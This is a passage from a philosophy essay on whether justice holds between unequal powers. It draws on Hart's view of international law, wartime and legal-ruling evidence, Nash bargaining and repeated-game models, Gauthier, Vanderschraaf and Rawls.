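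The deterrents he lists protect some states much better than others. The Melians argued that other states might join in and that war is unpredictable, and the Athenians considered both points and decided to take the risk.

Hart leaves open whether atomic weapons, "when available to all", will redress the balance of power and make international law more like a country's criminal law. Only nine of nearly two hundred states are known or believed to have them, so they have mostly added to the inequality between states.

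Even if every state had atomic weapons, they would probably not do for states what approximate equality does for people in Hart's account, where it gives people a reason to forbear and also makes punishment workable. Universal atomic weapons would make states equally vulnerable, but they would also make it far more dangerous for states to combine against an offender. Suppose ten states each had enough atomic weapons to destroy the other nine. Each would have an excellent reason not to attack the others. But if one of them seized a neighbour's province, the other nine could not safely force it to withdraw. A thief surrounded by nine villagers might injure one or two before they held him down, whereas this state could destroy all nine of its opponents.

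### How often the weaker side wins

Hart assumes that a state with far more soldiers and people can generally get its way. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) tested this assumption on a standard list of wars since 1800. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because great powers have commitments elsewhere. He counted a war as asymmetric if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

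In the book, Arreguín-Toft reports that the stronger side won 71.5 per cent of 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003, and the weaker side won 28.5 per cent. The weaker side's share rose from 11.8 per cent in 1800–49 to 20.5 per cent in 1850–99, 34.9 per cent in 1900–49 and 51.2 per cent in 1950–99. In that last period, the stronger side lost about half the wars despite its enormous material advantage.

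Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on whether the two sides take the same strategic approach. If both fight conventional battles, the stronger army usually wins quickly. If the weaker side turns to guerrilla warfare, avoiding battle and making the occupation hard to sustain, a conventional army may fight for years until the public at home gives up. The stronger side won 76 per cent of wars in which both sides took the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of those in which their approaches differed. The United States lost in Vietnam even though, by his measure, it had about 49 times the power of North Vietnam, not counting American allies.

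The match of strategies explains only part of the trend. Wars in which the two sides took differing approaches rose from 5.9 per cent of asymmetric wars in the first period to 22.2 per cent in the last. If the success rate of each combination had stayed the same, this change would have raised the weaker side's share of victories from about 26 per cent to about 33 per cent. The actual rise, from 12 to 51 per cent, was more than five times as large. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the spread of nationalism or of modern small arms, both of which Arreguín-Toft considers.

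The figures also overstate the success of the weaker side in some ways. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. His list includes only wars, so it leaves out every occasion when a weak state gave in to a threat without fighting, as the Melians would have done if they had agreed to pay tribute.

More importantly, guerrillas depend partly on their enemy's restraint. They leave their families and farms within the invader's reach, and they need a friendly population to feed and hide them. Arreguín-Toft argues that an invader willing to attack that population will usually win. Russian forces defeated the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus in 1859 after felling the forests that had sheltered them. In the South African War of 1899–1902, Boer commanders chose to fight on as guerrillas partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. The British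 won the war after putting Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. In 1967, by contrast, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara concluded that breaking North Vietnam's will would take something close to genocide.

The data therefore count against Hart's picture of giants among pygmies, since strong states often fail to secure control. But they do not show that weak states are approximately equal to strong ones in the sense his argument requires. A weak state whose survival depends on its enemy's reluctance to massacre civilians is relying on what Hume called humanity, which did not protect the Melians from Athens.

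### Great powers and international rulings

Hart's claim that law stays away from vital issues suggests that great powers will obey rulings on trade or fishing but not rulings that threaten their security. The South China Sea dispute fits this well. As Fortune (2016) reported, the Philippines brought a case against China in early 2013, and China refused to take part, saying the tribunal had no jurisdiction. In July 2016 the tribunal rejected China's claims, but nobody could enforce its decision. An opinion piece from a think tank, ICAS's *A flawed legal fantasy rooted in arrogance*, has since called the ruling "a dead letter gathering dust".

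The day before the ruling, the American political scientist Graham Allison (2016) predicted in *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* that China would ignore it. He argued that none of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling when it believed the ruling infringed its sovereignty or security. The best-known American example is from 1986, when the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

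The words "in its own view" make Allison's claim very hard to refute. If a great power obeys a ruling, he can say that it did not consider the matter vital. Hart has the same problem, since he puts "vital" in quotation marks without saying who decides what is vital. The claim would be more informative if someone listed the vital issues in advance and then checked how often great powers gave way on them.

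States also sometimes comply partially or late. In a passage that DefenceTalk reprinted, Allison cites a case that the Netherlands brought against Russia, whose navy had boarded a Dutch ship and detained the crew. Russia refused to take part in the case, but in 2019 it paid the Netherlands 2.7 million euros to settle it. The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?* objects that Allison makes China's defiance look normal, and argues that small countries can eventually prevail. A ruling can help them by giving other states a shared standard to cite, much as the Melians hoped to keep appeals to fairness available to everyone.

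Great powers comply more readily when a party of similar strength can hurt them. In 2003 the United States lifted its tariffs on imported steel after the World Trade Organization ruled against them and the European Union prepared to retaliate. The two economies were similar in size, so the case is closer to Hart's approximate equals than to Athens and Melos.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* quotes the American lawyer Louis Henkin's remark that nearly all nations keep nearly all their obligations under international law nearly all the time. Hart could agree, because most of these obligations concern matters that no state would go to war over. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner question whether the rules cause this compliance, since states may be doing what suits them anyway.

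Hart's statement that sanctions between states are impossible is too strong. Inequality has made organised sanctions selective, since states can sometimes punish a weak offender together but cannot lawfully punish the strongest. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council authorised UN members to use force, and they drove Iraq out. But the five permanent members arranged to have a veto over such decisions, so the Council cannot use force against any of them.

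States can also impose a milder sanction by denying a law-breaker the benefits of cooperation, for example by shutting it out of a trade agreement. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro call this "outcasting". Weaker states can use it against a stronger one if they have something it wants. Outcasting relies on the offender's dependence rather than its vulnerability, so it has little effect on a state that can do without the others.

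### What Hart's legal critics dispute

Many international lawyers think that Hart misjudged their subject. Payandeh quotes the British lawyer Ian Brownlie, who counted Hart among theorists writing "from a position of relative ignorance". Waldron (2013), in *International Law*, finds both insight and "obtuseness" in Hart's chapter. Critics mainly object to Hart's view that states have a set of rules rather than a legal system, because they lack an agreed test for identifying which rules are law. They point out that international law has changed greatly since 1961, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make and interpret treaties, now partly serves as such a test.

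In *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?*, Lefkowitz (2017) defends Hart by arguing that his critics have misread him. On this reading, Hart calls international law "primitive" mainly because it lacks a division of labour between separate bodies that make, apply and enforce the rules. It still largely lacks one, although there are many more international courts than in Hart's day.

This dispute has little bearing on Hart's claim about unequal power. Even if states had a perfect test for identifying law, a great power could still break the law with impunity. Waldron counts Hart's discussion of missing sanctions among the chapter's insights.

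One of Payandeh's objections does bear on power. He argues that Hart compared international law mainly with criminal and private law, and that it looks less unusual beside constitutional law. No police force is ready to arrest a government that defies its own constitutional court, yet governments often obey such courts. If they do so without a stronger power to compel them, great powers might obey international courts too. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a government relies on its own officials, soldiers and voters, who may turn against it if it ignores the constitution. The Philippines cannot put that kind of pressure on the Chinese government, so a ruling in its favour can influence China only through China's other interests or through opinion inside China.

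### Carney and the Athenian maxim in 2026

Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, discussed the Athenian envoys' view at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 (Carney 2026, *Davos 2026*). He said that every day seems to bring a reminder that strong countries do as they please and "the weak must suffer what they must". He attributed the saying to Thucydides and objected to its being presented as inevitable. The view, he said, tempts weaker countries to go along with stronger ones in the hope of staying safe, but compliance will not protect them.

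Carney left out the first half of the envoys' sentence, that right is in question only between equals in power. He did not deny that this had often been true in practice, and admitted that Canada and similar countries had always known the rules-based international order was partly a fiction, since the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them. Canada had gone along with the fiction because it was useful, and because American power helped provide open sea lanes and a stable financial system.

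Carney proposed that middle powers combine. A country that negotiates alone with a much stronger one has to accept what it is offered, and such countries compete to be the most accommodating. He suggested different coalitions for different issues, including buyers' clubs for critical minerals and a link between the European Union and the Trans-Pacific trade partnership that would cover 1.5 billion people.

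An example shows why this might work. Suppose a great power does 3 per cent of its trade with each of ten middle powers, and each of them does 30 per cent of its trade with the great power. In a trade war with any one of them, the great power risks 3 per cent of its trade while its opponent risks 30 per cent. If all ten act together, both sides risk 30 per cent. But the great power can offer one member a private deal to leave the group, and each member has to worry that another will accept first.

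Carney also repeated a version of the Melians' warning about neutrals, arguing that great powers cannot keep exploiting their relationships for ever, because their allies will look for other partners. This threat is more serious for a modern great power that depends on its allies' markets and minerals than it was for Athens. But Carney conceded that great powers can go it alone "for now".

Carney's speech appealed both to strength and to values such as human rights and territorial integrity, and these sometimes conflict. He said that "countries earn the right to principled stands by reducing their vulnerability to retaliation". This is sensible advice about what a government can safely say. Taken literally, it would mean that a country too weak to resist has no right to object to its treatment, which is close to what the Athenians told the Melians. Carney can hardly have meant that, since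 he also defended the right of Greenland, which has fewer than 60,000 people, to determine its own future.

Denmark and NATO back Greenland. A coalition protects the countries it admits, and it has most reason to admit those with minerals, markets or soldiers to contribute. The Melians could offer the Spartans only kinship and a convenient location. The Athenians correctly predicted that the Spartans would not cross the sea for either.

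## Bargaining between unequal parties

The Athenian envoys asked the Melians to compare paying tribute with losing a war. Bargaining theory, a branch of mathematics that took shape in the 1950s, starts from such comparisons. The disagreement point is what each party would get without an agreement, and theorists work out how changing it affects the terms. Their results show how much a stronger party gains from its strength and when it no longer has a reason to agree.

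### Braithwaite's two musicians

The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, used this mathematics to arbitrate between two neighbours who disturb each other's playing, Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter. Each would most like to play alone, but Rawls (1971) explains in *A Theory of Justice* that they differ about the worst outcome. Matthew would rather they both played at once than that neither did, while Luke would rather neither played. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should have 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

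Matthew gets more because he can better tolerate a failure to agree. Either man can play every evening whatever the other does, and if both do, the noise is constant. Luke likes that outcome least of all, but Matthew can put up with it. This is an example of threat advantage, in which a party gets better terms because failure to agree would hurt it less than it would hurt the other party.

The following scores reproduce the result. Luke gives 7 to an evening when he plays alone, 4 to one when Matthew does, 2 to silence and 1 to noise. Matthew gives 10 to playing alone, 3 to Luke's playing alone, 2 to noise and 1 to silence. There is no natural unit for comparing one man's preferences with another's, so Braithwaite proposed a scale on which 4 of Luke's points are equal to 5 of Matthew's. Luke plays alone on 17 evenings in 43 and averages 4.19 points more than constant noise would give him.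 Matthew plays alone on the other 26 and averages 5.23 points more than he would get from constant noise. On Braithwaite's scale, the two gains are equal.

If the landlord bans all music until the two men agree, failure to agree brings silence instead of noise. The division that gives them equal gains over silence is 26 evenings for Luke and 17 for Matthew, the reverse of the earlier division, though their tastes and the pleasure each gets from playing haven't changed.

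Rawls changed the instruments to make the result look worse. If Matthew plays the drums and does not care whether Luke plays his violin, Luke has nothing to threaten him with, and by the same analysis it is fair for Matthew to play as often as he likes. Rawls took this to show that the starting point for a bargain itself needs a moral defence. The analysis is sensible enough as advice to Luke about what he can get, but much less convincing as an account of what Matthew owes him.

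### Nash's rule

In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash proposed a general rule for dividing what two parties can gain by agreeing. If their shares are *x* and *y*, and they would get *a* and *b* without an agreement, they should choose the division that makes (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*) as large as possible. Nash derived the rule from conditions he thought any reasonable solution should meet, such as equal shares for parties in identical positions. In *Bargaining Theory*, Vanderschraaf (2023) treats Nash's bargaining problem as a framework for thinking about the social contract.

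Suppose two parties can share 100 units, and each values every unit equally. The product of their gains is largest when the gains are equal, so each party gets what it would have had without a deal plus half of the remainder.

| Without an agreement | Payoffs (strong, weak) | Shares under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither party gets anything | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| The strong party gets 40 by itself | 40, 0 | 70, 30 |
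| The strong party gets 100 by itself | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| The strong party carries out a costly threat | −10, −40 | 65, 35 |
| Both parties carry out such threats | −50, −50 | 50, 50 |

When the strong party can get 40 units by itself, only 60 depend on agreement, and each side gains 30, for a product of 900. If they split the 100 units equally, the strong party would gain only 10 and the weak party 50, for a product of 500. When the strong party can get all 100 by itself, the parties have nothing to bargain over, because anything the strong party gave away would leave it worse off than no agreement.

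Nash's rule also covers the cases between no power and equal power, which Hume left open, at least for the terms of an agreement. The weak party's share falls by half a unit for every unit that the strong party can get alone, and reaches zero only when the strong party can get everything alone.

Math is Fun's *Bargaining Theory Introduction* describes multiplying the two parties' gains to find the fairest balance. This rule, Nash's solution, treats the gains evenly but takes as given what each party would have without an agreement, however that came about. Rawls mentions the economist Amartya Sen as a critic who found the solution ethically defective for this sort of reason. A labourer who will go hungry without a job may agree to terrible wages, and the gain to both sides does not make those wages fair.

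Poverty can lower a party's share even when the disagreement payoffs are equal. Suppose that two parties are dividing 100 units and neither gets anything without an agreement. One values every unit equally, while the other is poor and values its first few units far more than its last. If *y* units are worth the square root of *y* to the poor party, it gets about 33 units under Nash's rule, because it is more anxious to get something than to hold out for more. Two people could therefore be equally able to hurt each other and still reach very unequal terms.

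### Threats that cost something to carry out

The strong party can also improve its terms by making failure to agree worse for the other side. Suppose that neither party gets anything without an agreement, but one can burn down the other's barn. The owner would lose 40 units and the arsonist 10. If the arsonist is sure to do it whenever talks fail, the disagreement payoffs become −10 for him and −40 for the owner, and the shares change from 50 each to 65 and 35. He gains 15 units without burning the barn. In this example, the gain from a threat is half the difference between the two parties' losses if it is carried out.

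But the threat works only if the owner believes it. Once talks have failed, burning the barn leaves the arsonist 10 units worse off and brings him nothing, so he would be foolish to do it. In 1953 Nash dealt with this problem by assuming that the parties could bind themselves to their threats in advance. In practice, a reputation for carrying out threats serves much the same purpose.

If the owner can burn the arsonist's barn in return, at the same cost, both payoffs fall to −50 and the equal division returns. Hobbes's weak man is in this position, since he needs only to be able to do enough damage, not to win a fight. But a breakdown now leaves each party 100 units worse off than an agreement would, instead of 50.

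### When it pays to keep an agreement

Nash assumed that the parties would keep whatever agreement they reached. Game theorists usually study the temptation to break an agreement with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two parties choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets *R*. If both cheat, each gets its conflict payoff, *P*, which is less than *R*. If only one cheats, the cheat gets *T*, which is more than *R*, and the other party gets less than *P*.

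Suppose each party cooperates until the other cheats and never cooperates again after that. Let *w* be the weight a party gives to the next round compared with this one. It is less than 1, because people are impatient and because their dealings may end. A party that always cooperates gets *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − *w*) in total. A party that cheats gets *T* once and *P* from then on, which is worth *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good if

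*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The numerator is what a party gains by cheating once. The denominator is larger when conflict would hurt that party more, so a party with a lot to fear from conflict will cooperate even if it cares little about the future.

With *T* = 5 and *R* = 3, a party whose conflict payoff is 1 must place a weight of at least 0.5 on future payoffs to keep cooperating. If it becomes strong enough to get 2.5 from conflict, it needs a weight of at least 0.8. If the only reason to discount the future is that the relationship might end, these weights correspond to relationships that last two and five rounds on average. At a conflict payoff of 3, the required weight is 1, which no party can meet. The strong party then does as well from conflict as from cooperation, so it has no reason to pass up the gain from cheating. The weak party's threshold is still 0.5, but cooperation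 lasts only if both parties meet their thresholds.

The weak party may be able to secure cooperation by accepting worse terms. Suppose both sides give the future a weight of 0.7, and the strong party gets 2.5 from conflict and so would break an equal arrangement. If the weak party hands over half a unit in every round in which both cooperate, and the other payoffs stay the same, the lowest weight at which the strong party will cooperate falls to 0.6, while the weak party's rises to 0.625. Both are below 0.7, so the agreement holds. Even a strong party that gets 3 from conflict will cooperate at a weight of 0.7 if the weak party gives it two-thirds of a unit in each such round. Greater inequality of power may therefore leave an agreement in place while making it less equal, as Andreou's argument about restraint suggests.

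### Allies and onlookers

In this model, the premise of approximate equality means that *P* is low for everyone. That supports the claim that equality gives people a motive to comply, and the weak party's payments support the claim that relative strength shapes the terms. The model does not address who is owed justice, because the modeler must choose the players in advance.

The model also assumes that the two parties go on meeting. A strong party that can destroy the weak one, or disarm it for good, need not consider later rounds. Two-party models also leave out the possibility that the weak will join together, which Hobbes counted as one of the weak man's two sources of strength. Suppose a landowner can gain 10 units from the work of each of ten labourers, and can immediately replace any one of them with someone who will work for nothing. He loses nothing if a single labourer refuses, so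 Nash's rule gives that labourer nothing. If all ten refuse together and he cannot replace them, he gets nothing without an agreement, and the rule gives the labourers 50 of the 100 units.

Reputation can protect a weak party that has no allies. Suppose a strong party would get 3 from conflict with the weak one, and so has nothing to fear from it, but also deals with an equal, and would get only 1 from conflict with that equal. The equal will stop cooperating with anyone it sees cheating the weak. Since cheating the weak party would end the equal's cooperation anyway, the strong party does better to cheat both at once, gaining 4 units and then losing 2 in every later round. It will therefore treat both well if it gives the future a weight of at least two-thirds, although no weight would be enough if it dealt with the weak party alone.

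This reason to deal fairly is close to Hobbes's answer to the Foole, that he would lose his confederates if they found out he cheated. It applies only if an equal of the stronger party can see the cheating and objects to it. At Melos, the opinion of onlookers instead gave Athens a reason to be harsh.

### Gauthier's proviso

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive morality from rational bargaining without letting anyone profit from coercion. As Lehning (1990) explains in *Right constraints?*, Gauthier thought that a fair procedure gives an impartial result only if the parties start from impartial positions. He therefore restricted what they could bring to the bargain. His proviso, adapted from John Locke and Robert Nozick, forbids people to better their own position through dealings that worsen someone else's. A person may make another worse off only to avoid becoming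 worse off himself.

Gauthier judged whether one person makes another better or worse off by comparing the other's situation with what he could expect if the first person were absent. The armed man in the valley could still use his own hands if there were no farmers, but he could not take their grain. He therefore has a right to his own powers but not to theirs, and he must compensate them for any net loss he causes. He does not have to help them. If he walks past a drowning farmer, he has not made the farmer worse off in Gauthier's sense, since the farmer would also have drowned in his absence. The proviso also does not correct natural inequalities, so a talented person brings his talents to the bargain.

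Suppose the armed man would grow 20 units of food in the farmers' absence, and they would grow 60 in his. After he raids them, he has 40 and they have 20. If he stopped and they all worked together, they could produce 100. If they bargain from the results of the raids, Nash's rule gives him 60 and them 40. If they bargain from what each side would have had in the other's absence, it gives him 30 and them 70. Gauthier's rule maximizes the smallest proportion of the possible gain that anyone receives, but in this case it gives the same divisions.

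Under the proviso, the man would lose everything he gained by raiding and end up with 30 units. He already has 40, so he does better to refuse the agreement and go on raiding.

Gauthier had two answers to a party in this position. He argued that people who have been coerced have no reason to keep paying once the coercion stops, so an agreement that rewards coercion will not last. He also argued that threats harm both sides, and that rational people would do better if nobody made them. The first answer holds if the man hands over his gun as part of the agreement, but if he keeps it, the farmers have the same reason to pay as before. The second answer applies to people who might either make or receive a threat, and such people are roughly equal in power.

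Gauthier also defended the proviso from an impartial point of view. Lehning explains that Gauthier imagined an ideal chooser who knows that she is a particular person but not which one, and argued that she would forbid people to take advantage of one another. He wanted her choice to match that of real people who know who they are. Someone who might turn out to be a farmer would obviously choose a rule against raiding, but the man in the valley knows that he has the gun, so he lacks that reason to choose it.

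Other critics thought that Gauthier had assumed morality from the start. Lehning asks why, if morals rest on agreement, the parties' basic rights should not also be agreed on. He also finds it odd that Gauthier lets people bring unequal talents to the bargain but assumes that they are all equally good at bargaining. According to Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Vanderschraaf similarly complained that property rights should be part of what people gain by cooperating, not a condition they have to meet beforehand. Without the proviso, however, Gauthier's bargain would reward the man for his raids. Gauthier could keep the strong from profiting by coercion only by assuming something that they have no selfish reason to accept.

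According to Koons (1994), Gauthier thought justice was rational only under two conditions. Everyone must do worse when all are unjust than when all are just, and people must have a reasonably good chance of telling whether others are disposed to be just. The first condition fails if one party gets as much from conflict as from cooperation, and the second may fail if one party is very good at deceiving the rest.

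The same limit affects a common defence of hypothetical contracts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this defence as using an imaginary agreement to discover what reason requires of people when agreement would be possible and beneficial. If agreement would not benefit the stronger party, the thought experiment does not show what reason requires of that party.

Gauthier acknowledged that his theory differs from ordinary morality on who is protected. In a passage that Sugden quotes, he wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He excluded them because others have nothing to gain by cooperating with them. But that gain depends on who the others are. A healthy farmer is a useful partner for another farmer but may be no use to somebody with a machine that does the same work, so an able adult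 could fall outside this morality without changing in any way.

### Vanderschraaf on who needs to be equal

Vanderschraaf wanted to keep the idea that justice is mutual advantage while avoiding these exclusions. He began by revising the circumstances of justice. In the chapter "The Circumstances of Justice" of his book *Strategic Justice*, he criticises the standard list of conditions attributed to Hume because all of them can hold in Hobbes's state of nature and in the prisoner's dilemma, where justice is impossible. Equality of power is therefore not enough to make justice possible. For example, two equally strong people who meet for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma will both cheat if they care only for themselves, because each does better by cheating whatever the other does.

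Vanderschraaf replaces the list with two conditions. The parties must have more than one good arrangement available, each requiring everyone to contribute to a shared gain, and anyone who contributes must risk being let down by the others. In an earlier article, *The circumstances of justice* (2006), he argues that his conditions are necessary and sufficient for people to follow mutually beneficial practices that require some sacrifice.

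Neither condition is about strength, so two very unequal parties can satisfy both, as they did in the repeated game when the weak party handed over half a unit a round. Strength still matters indirectly, because the conditions fail if no arrangement offers the stronger party more than it could get by conflict. Vanderschraaf's theory also has no proviso that excludes gains from coercion. According to Sugden, Vanderschraaf compares a set of rules with a free-for-all in which everyone tries to gain at everyone else's expense. An arrangement that gives the armed man slightly more than his raids do would pass that test.

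### A game that protects people who cannot contribute

Vanderschraaf uses "vulnerable" to describe people who can never contribute, rather than people who are open to attack. Eriksson explains the game Vanderschraaf uses to show that a system of mutual advantage can protect those who can never contribute. The game works much like Sugden's collection for sick workmates.

In the basic game, people meet in pairs over an indefinite number of rounds and are assigned roles at random. One person, the provider, produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other, the recipient. An active recipient can accept the offer, or reject it and destroy the good, which leaves both with nothing. An inactive recipient can do neither, so the provider can safely keep everything. Nobody is the provider in every round, and people are inactive some of the time.

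Vanderschraaf's solution relies on reputation. Everyone starts innocent. A provider gives half to an innocent recipient, active or not, and nothing to a guilty one. Anyone who gives an innocent recipient less than half becomes guilty, and active recipients then reject all his offers.

To see why this can work, suppose the good is worth 100 units and an innocent person gets 50 in every round. A provider who meets an inactive recipient can gain an extra 50 by keeping it all. He is then guilty, and in later rounds he gets the 100 units only when he is the provider and meets another inactive person. If that happens in one round in ten, he averages 10 units a round instead of 50. He therefore gains 50 now by cheating but loses an average of 40 in each later round, so he will share if he values each round at least 0.56 times as much as the one before it.

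The result depends on strong assumptions. Everyone must know who has cheated whom, and the relationship must be likely to continue. Active recipients must be willing to turn down even a generous offer from a guilty provider. And people must expect to be inactive often enough that they prefer the inclusive rule to one that protects only active recipients. Eriksson reports Vanderschraaf's calculation for a person who meets an inactive recipient every time he is a provider. That person still does better under the inclusive rule if he is inactive more than about 29 per cent of the time.

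Eriksson objects that this does not explain why anyone would include people who are *always* inactive. As in Sugden's scheme, the able members would gain still more by leaving them out, and it is usually easy to tell who they are. She adds that rational egoists can sustain almost any behaviour with the right punishments, so being able to enforce an inclusive rule does not give them a reason to adopt one. Vanderschraaf requires contributions only from people who can make them, which she considers a moral assumption of the kind he criticised in Gauthier.

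*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that such a theory cannot protect the vulnerable from the objection that it might not. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first objection, but whether the vulnerable are protected still depends on which rule a society happens to have. Vanderschraaf has suggested that his approach may include too much, since a society could enforce duties towards embryos or some animals in the same way.

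The game also has a good deal of equality built into it. Every active recipient, however weak in other ways, can destroy what the provider has made, and every provider will later need someone else's goods. Hart's strong man would fit this game because he has to sleep, and so is inactive part of the time. But suppose a provider were never inactive, needed nothing from anyone, and had goods that nobody could destroy. Active recipients would then have no more power over him than inactive ones. He could keep all 100 units in every round and would lose nothing when the others declared him guilty.

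## Rawls: rough equality without terms set by threats

The armed man in the valley turns down Gauthier's terms because he knows he has the gun. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls removes this knowledge by imagining people who choose the basic principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows his own class, intelligence or strength. He calls this situation the original position. Anyone can enter it at any time by setting aside arguments that depend on such knowledge. Rawls thinks people there would choose equal basic rights for everyone, and would allow inequalities of wealth and authority only if these benefited everyone, the worst-off in particular.

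### The circumstances of justice

In section 22, Rawls divides the circumstances of justice into two groups. In the objective circumstances, many individuals live at the same time in the same territory. They have roughly similar powers of body and mind, or at any rate none can dominate the rest. Each is vulnerable to attack, and the others can block anyone's plans by uniting against him. Resources are moderately scarce, so people gain by cooperating but cannot all have everything they want.

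The subjective circumstances concern people's aims and beliefs. People's needs are similar or complementary enough for them to work together, but they have different plans of life and make conflicting claims. These plans need not be selfish, since even saints can come into serious conflict if their ideals are opposed. People also have limited knowledge and biased judgement, and they disagree about religion, philosophy and politics.

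Rawls requires more equality here than Hume, who excluded only creatures incapable of all resistance. A group could pass Hume's test and still be weak enough for its neighbours to dominate.

Rawls often shortens his list of the circumstances of justice to moderate scarcity and conflicting claims between people who take no interest in one another's interests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the main circumstances as moderate scarcity and a plurality of worldviews. Both short versions omit equality of power. The armed man and the farmers make conflicting claims to a limited harvest, so they are in the circumstances of justice according to Rawls's short list, but not according to his full list, because the armed man can dominate the farmers.

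Without these circumstances, Rawls writes, there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be no occasion for physical courage if nothing threatened life or limb. The comparison fits a land of plenty, where nobody has to be fair about sharing, much better than it fits domination, since farmers who lose their grain to an armed man have more occasion than most people to talk about justice.

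### Why threats do not set the terms

In section 23, one of Rawls's conditions on any principle of justice is that it must rank people's conflicting claims. He rules out trial by combat, even though a fight produces a winner, because people accept principles of justice precisely to avoid settling matters by force and cunning. The ranking must depend on relevant facts about people other than their social position or their capacity to intimidate. He therefore assumes that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice", and uses Braithwaite's two musicians as an illustration.

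Rawls denies that a definition can settle anything fundamental, so he could answer the charge that he wins the argument by definition. He says that the merit of these conditions depends on the theory they lead to. A follower of Hobbes may therefore reject the condition, but must then defend a theory in which people are entitled to whatever they can extort.

The veil also makes threats useless in the original position. Nobody can threaten to hold out for principles that favour him, because he does not know which principles those are. People cannot form factions for the same reason. In his later *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls says that the veil removes differences in bargaining advantage, and he stipulates that the parties have no will to dominate others. They know that if they fail to agree, everyone will be left to pursue his own aims as he pleases, but nobody knows whether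 he would then do well or badly.

When the strong party could get 40 of the 100 units by itself, Nash's rule gave it 70 and the weak party 30. Behind the veil, each of Rawls's parties has to choose one rule for both positions. They would prefer an equal split, because it leaves the worse-off party with 50 instead of 30. If giving one party more raised production enough for the two to get 65 and 55, they would prefer that to equality, because the worse-off party would get 55 instead of 50.

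Suppose that the strong party could get 80 by itself and refuses to cooperate for less than 85. The weak party would get 15 if it agreed and nothing if it did not. Giving the strong party 85 therefore seems to benefit the worse-off party, as Rawls's principle requires, and so threat advantage again affects the terms. Rawls can reply that people in a just society want to act on its principles, so the strong party would not hold out. He says that the principles come from a decision to stop people from using natural talents and social luck as "counters in a quest for political and economic advantage". This is a good reply if the strong party already accepts that purpose.

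Equality enters Rawls's theory in two ways. As one of the circumstances of justice, it is the fact that people are roughly equal in strength. In the original position, it is the moral requirement that everyone be represented equally in the choice of principles, which would make sense even if people's strength varied enormously. Rawls therefore keeps the claim that rough equality helps explain why people need justice, but rejects the claim that relative strength should shape its terms. Barry and Nussbaum both objected to his keeping the factual condition at all.

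It is hard to tell how much the condition of rough equality restricts Rawls's theory. In section 21 he writes that the parties choose principles that hold whatever the state of society. Two sections later he says that such principles always hold, but adds in brackets "under the circumstances of justice". If this qualification limits the principles' scope, they were never meant for a society in which one member can dominate the rest. The theory would then leave open what the strong owe the weak in such a society, whereas Hume concludes that they owe them no justice.

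### Moral personality with and without power

In section 77, Rawls bases claims to justice on moral personality and does not mention strength. Moral personality is the capacity to have a conception of one's own good, expressed in a plan of life, and the capacity to acquire a sense of justice, meaning an effective desire to act on principles of justice.

Rawls holds that anyone with these capacities to a minimum degree has a claim to equal justice. He compares this with being inside a circle, since a point near the edge is inside just as much as a point at the centre. People who are better at applying principles of justice may make better judges, but they do not have more basic rights. The capacities count even before they develop, so infants are included.

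Rawls says that the capacity for moral personality is sufficient for equal justice and leaves open whether it is also necessary. He thinks the answer makes little practical difference, because nearly all human beings have the capacity and because denying anyone justice for lacking it would endanger just institutions. At the end of the section he leans towards making it necessary, writing that we do not seem to owe "strict justice" to creatures without the capacity, though we do owe animals compassion.

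Suppose Hume's weak creatures have moral personality. They can keep a promise, testify honestly in a dispute and accept a fair division that goes against them, even though they could never make anyone regret cheating them. Rawls holds that those who can give justice are owed justice. The creatures can give it, so on this account they have the same basic rights as the people who could overpower them.

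Rawls's natural duties also protect them. These duties hold between all moral persons, regardless of their promises or shared institutions, and include duties not to injure others and to help them when the risk or loss to oneself is not too great. Rawls adds a duty of mutual respect, which requires people to consider others' situation from their point of view and to give them reasons for actions that affect their interests. Rawls can therefore answer Ridge's case of the space travellers, which was awkward for Hume. The travellers fail to respect rational beings if they drag them off their planet without regard for their objections, even if this saves their lives.

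Section 22 still seems to imply that questions of justice do not arise here, since the strong can dominate the creatures. Section 77 is the better guide, because there Rawls asks which beings have claims. He says the only decisive contingency is whether a being has the capacity for a sense of justice. On this reading, the circumstances of justice describe the usual setting in which people need principles, and a moral person keeps his rights even if he is too weak to fit that description.

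A being with overwhelming power and moral personality would have the same duties and basic rights as everyone else. Its strength would be a natural asset and would entitle it to nothing extra. An equally powerful being with no capacity for a sense of justice could not act on principles of justice, so people could only try to protect themselves from it, as they do from floods. Rawls does not discuss either being, but he remarks in section 78 that his conception of autonomy is suited to human beings and that the one suited to "superior or inferior natures" is most likely different.

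### Saving for people who cannot answer

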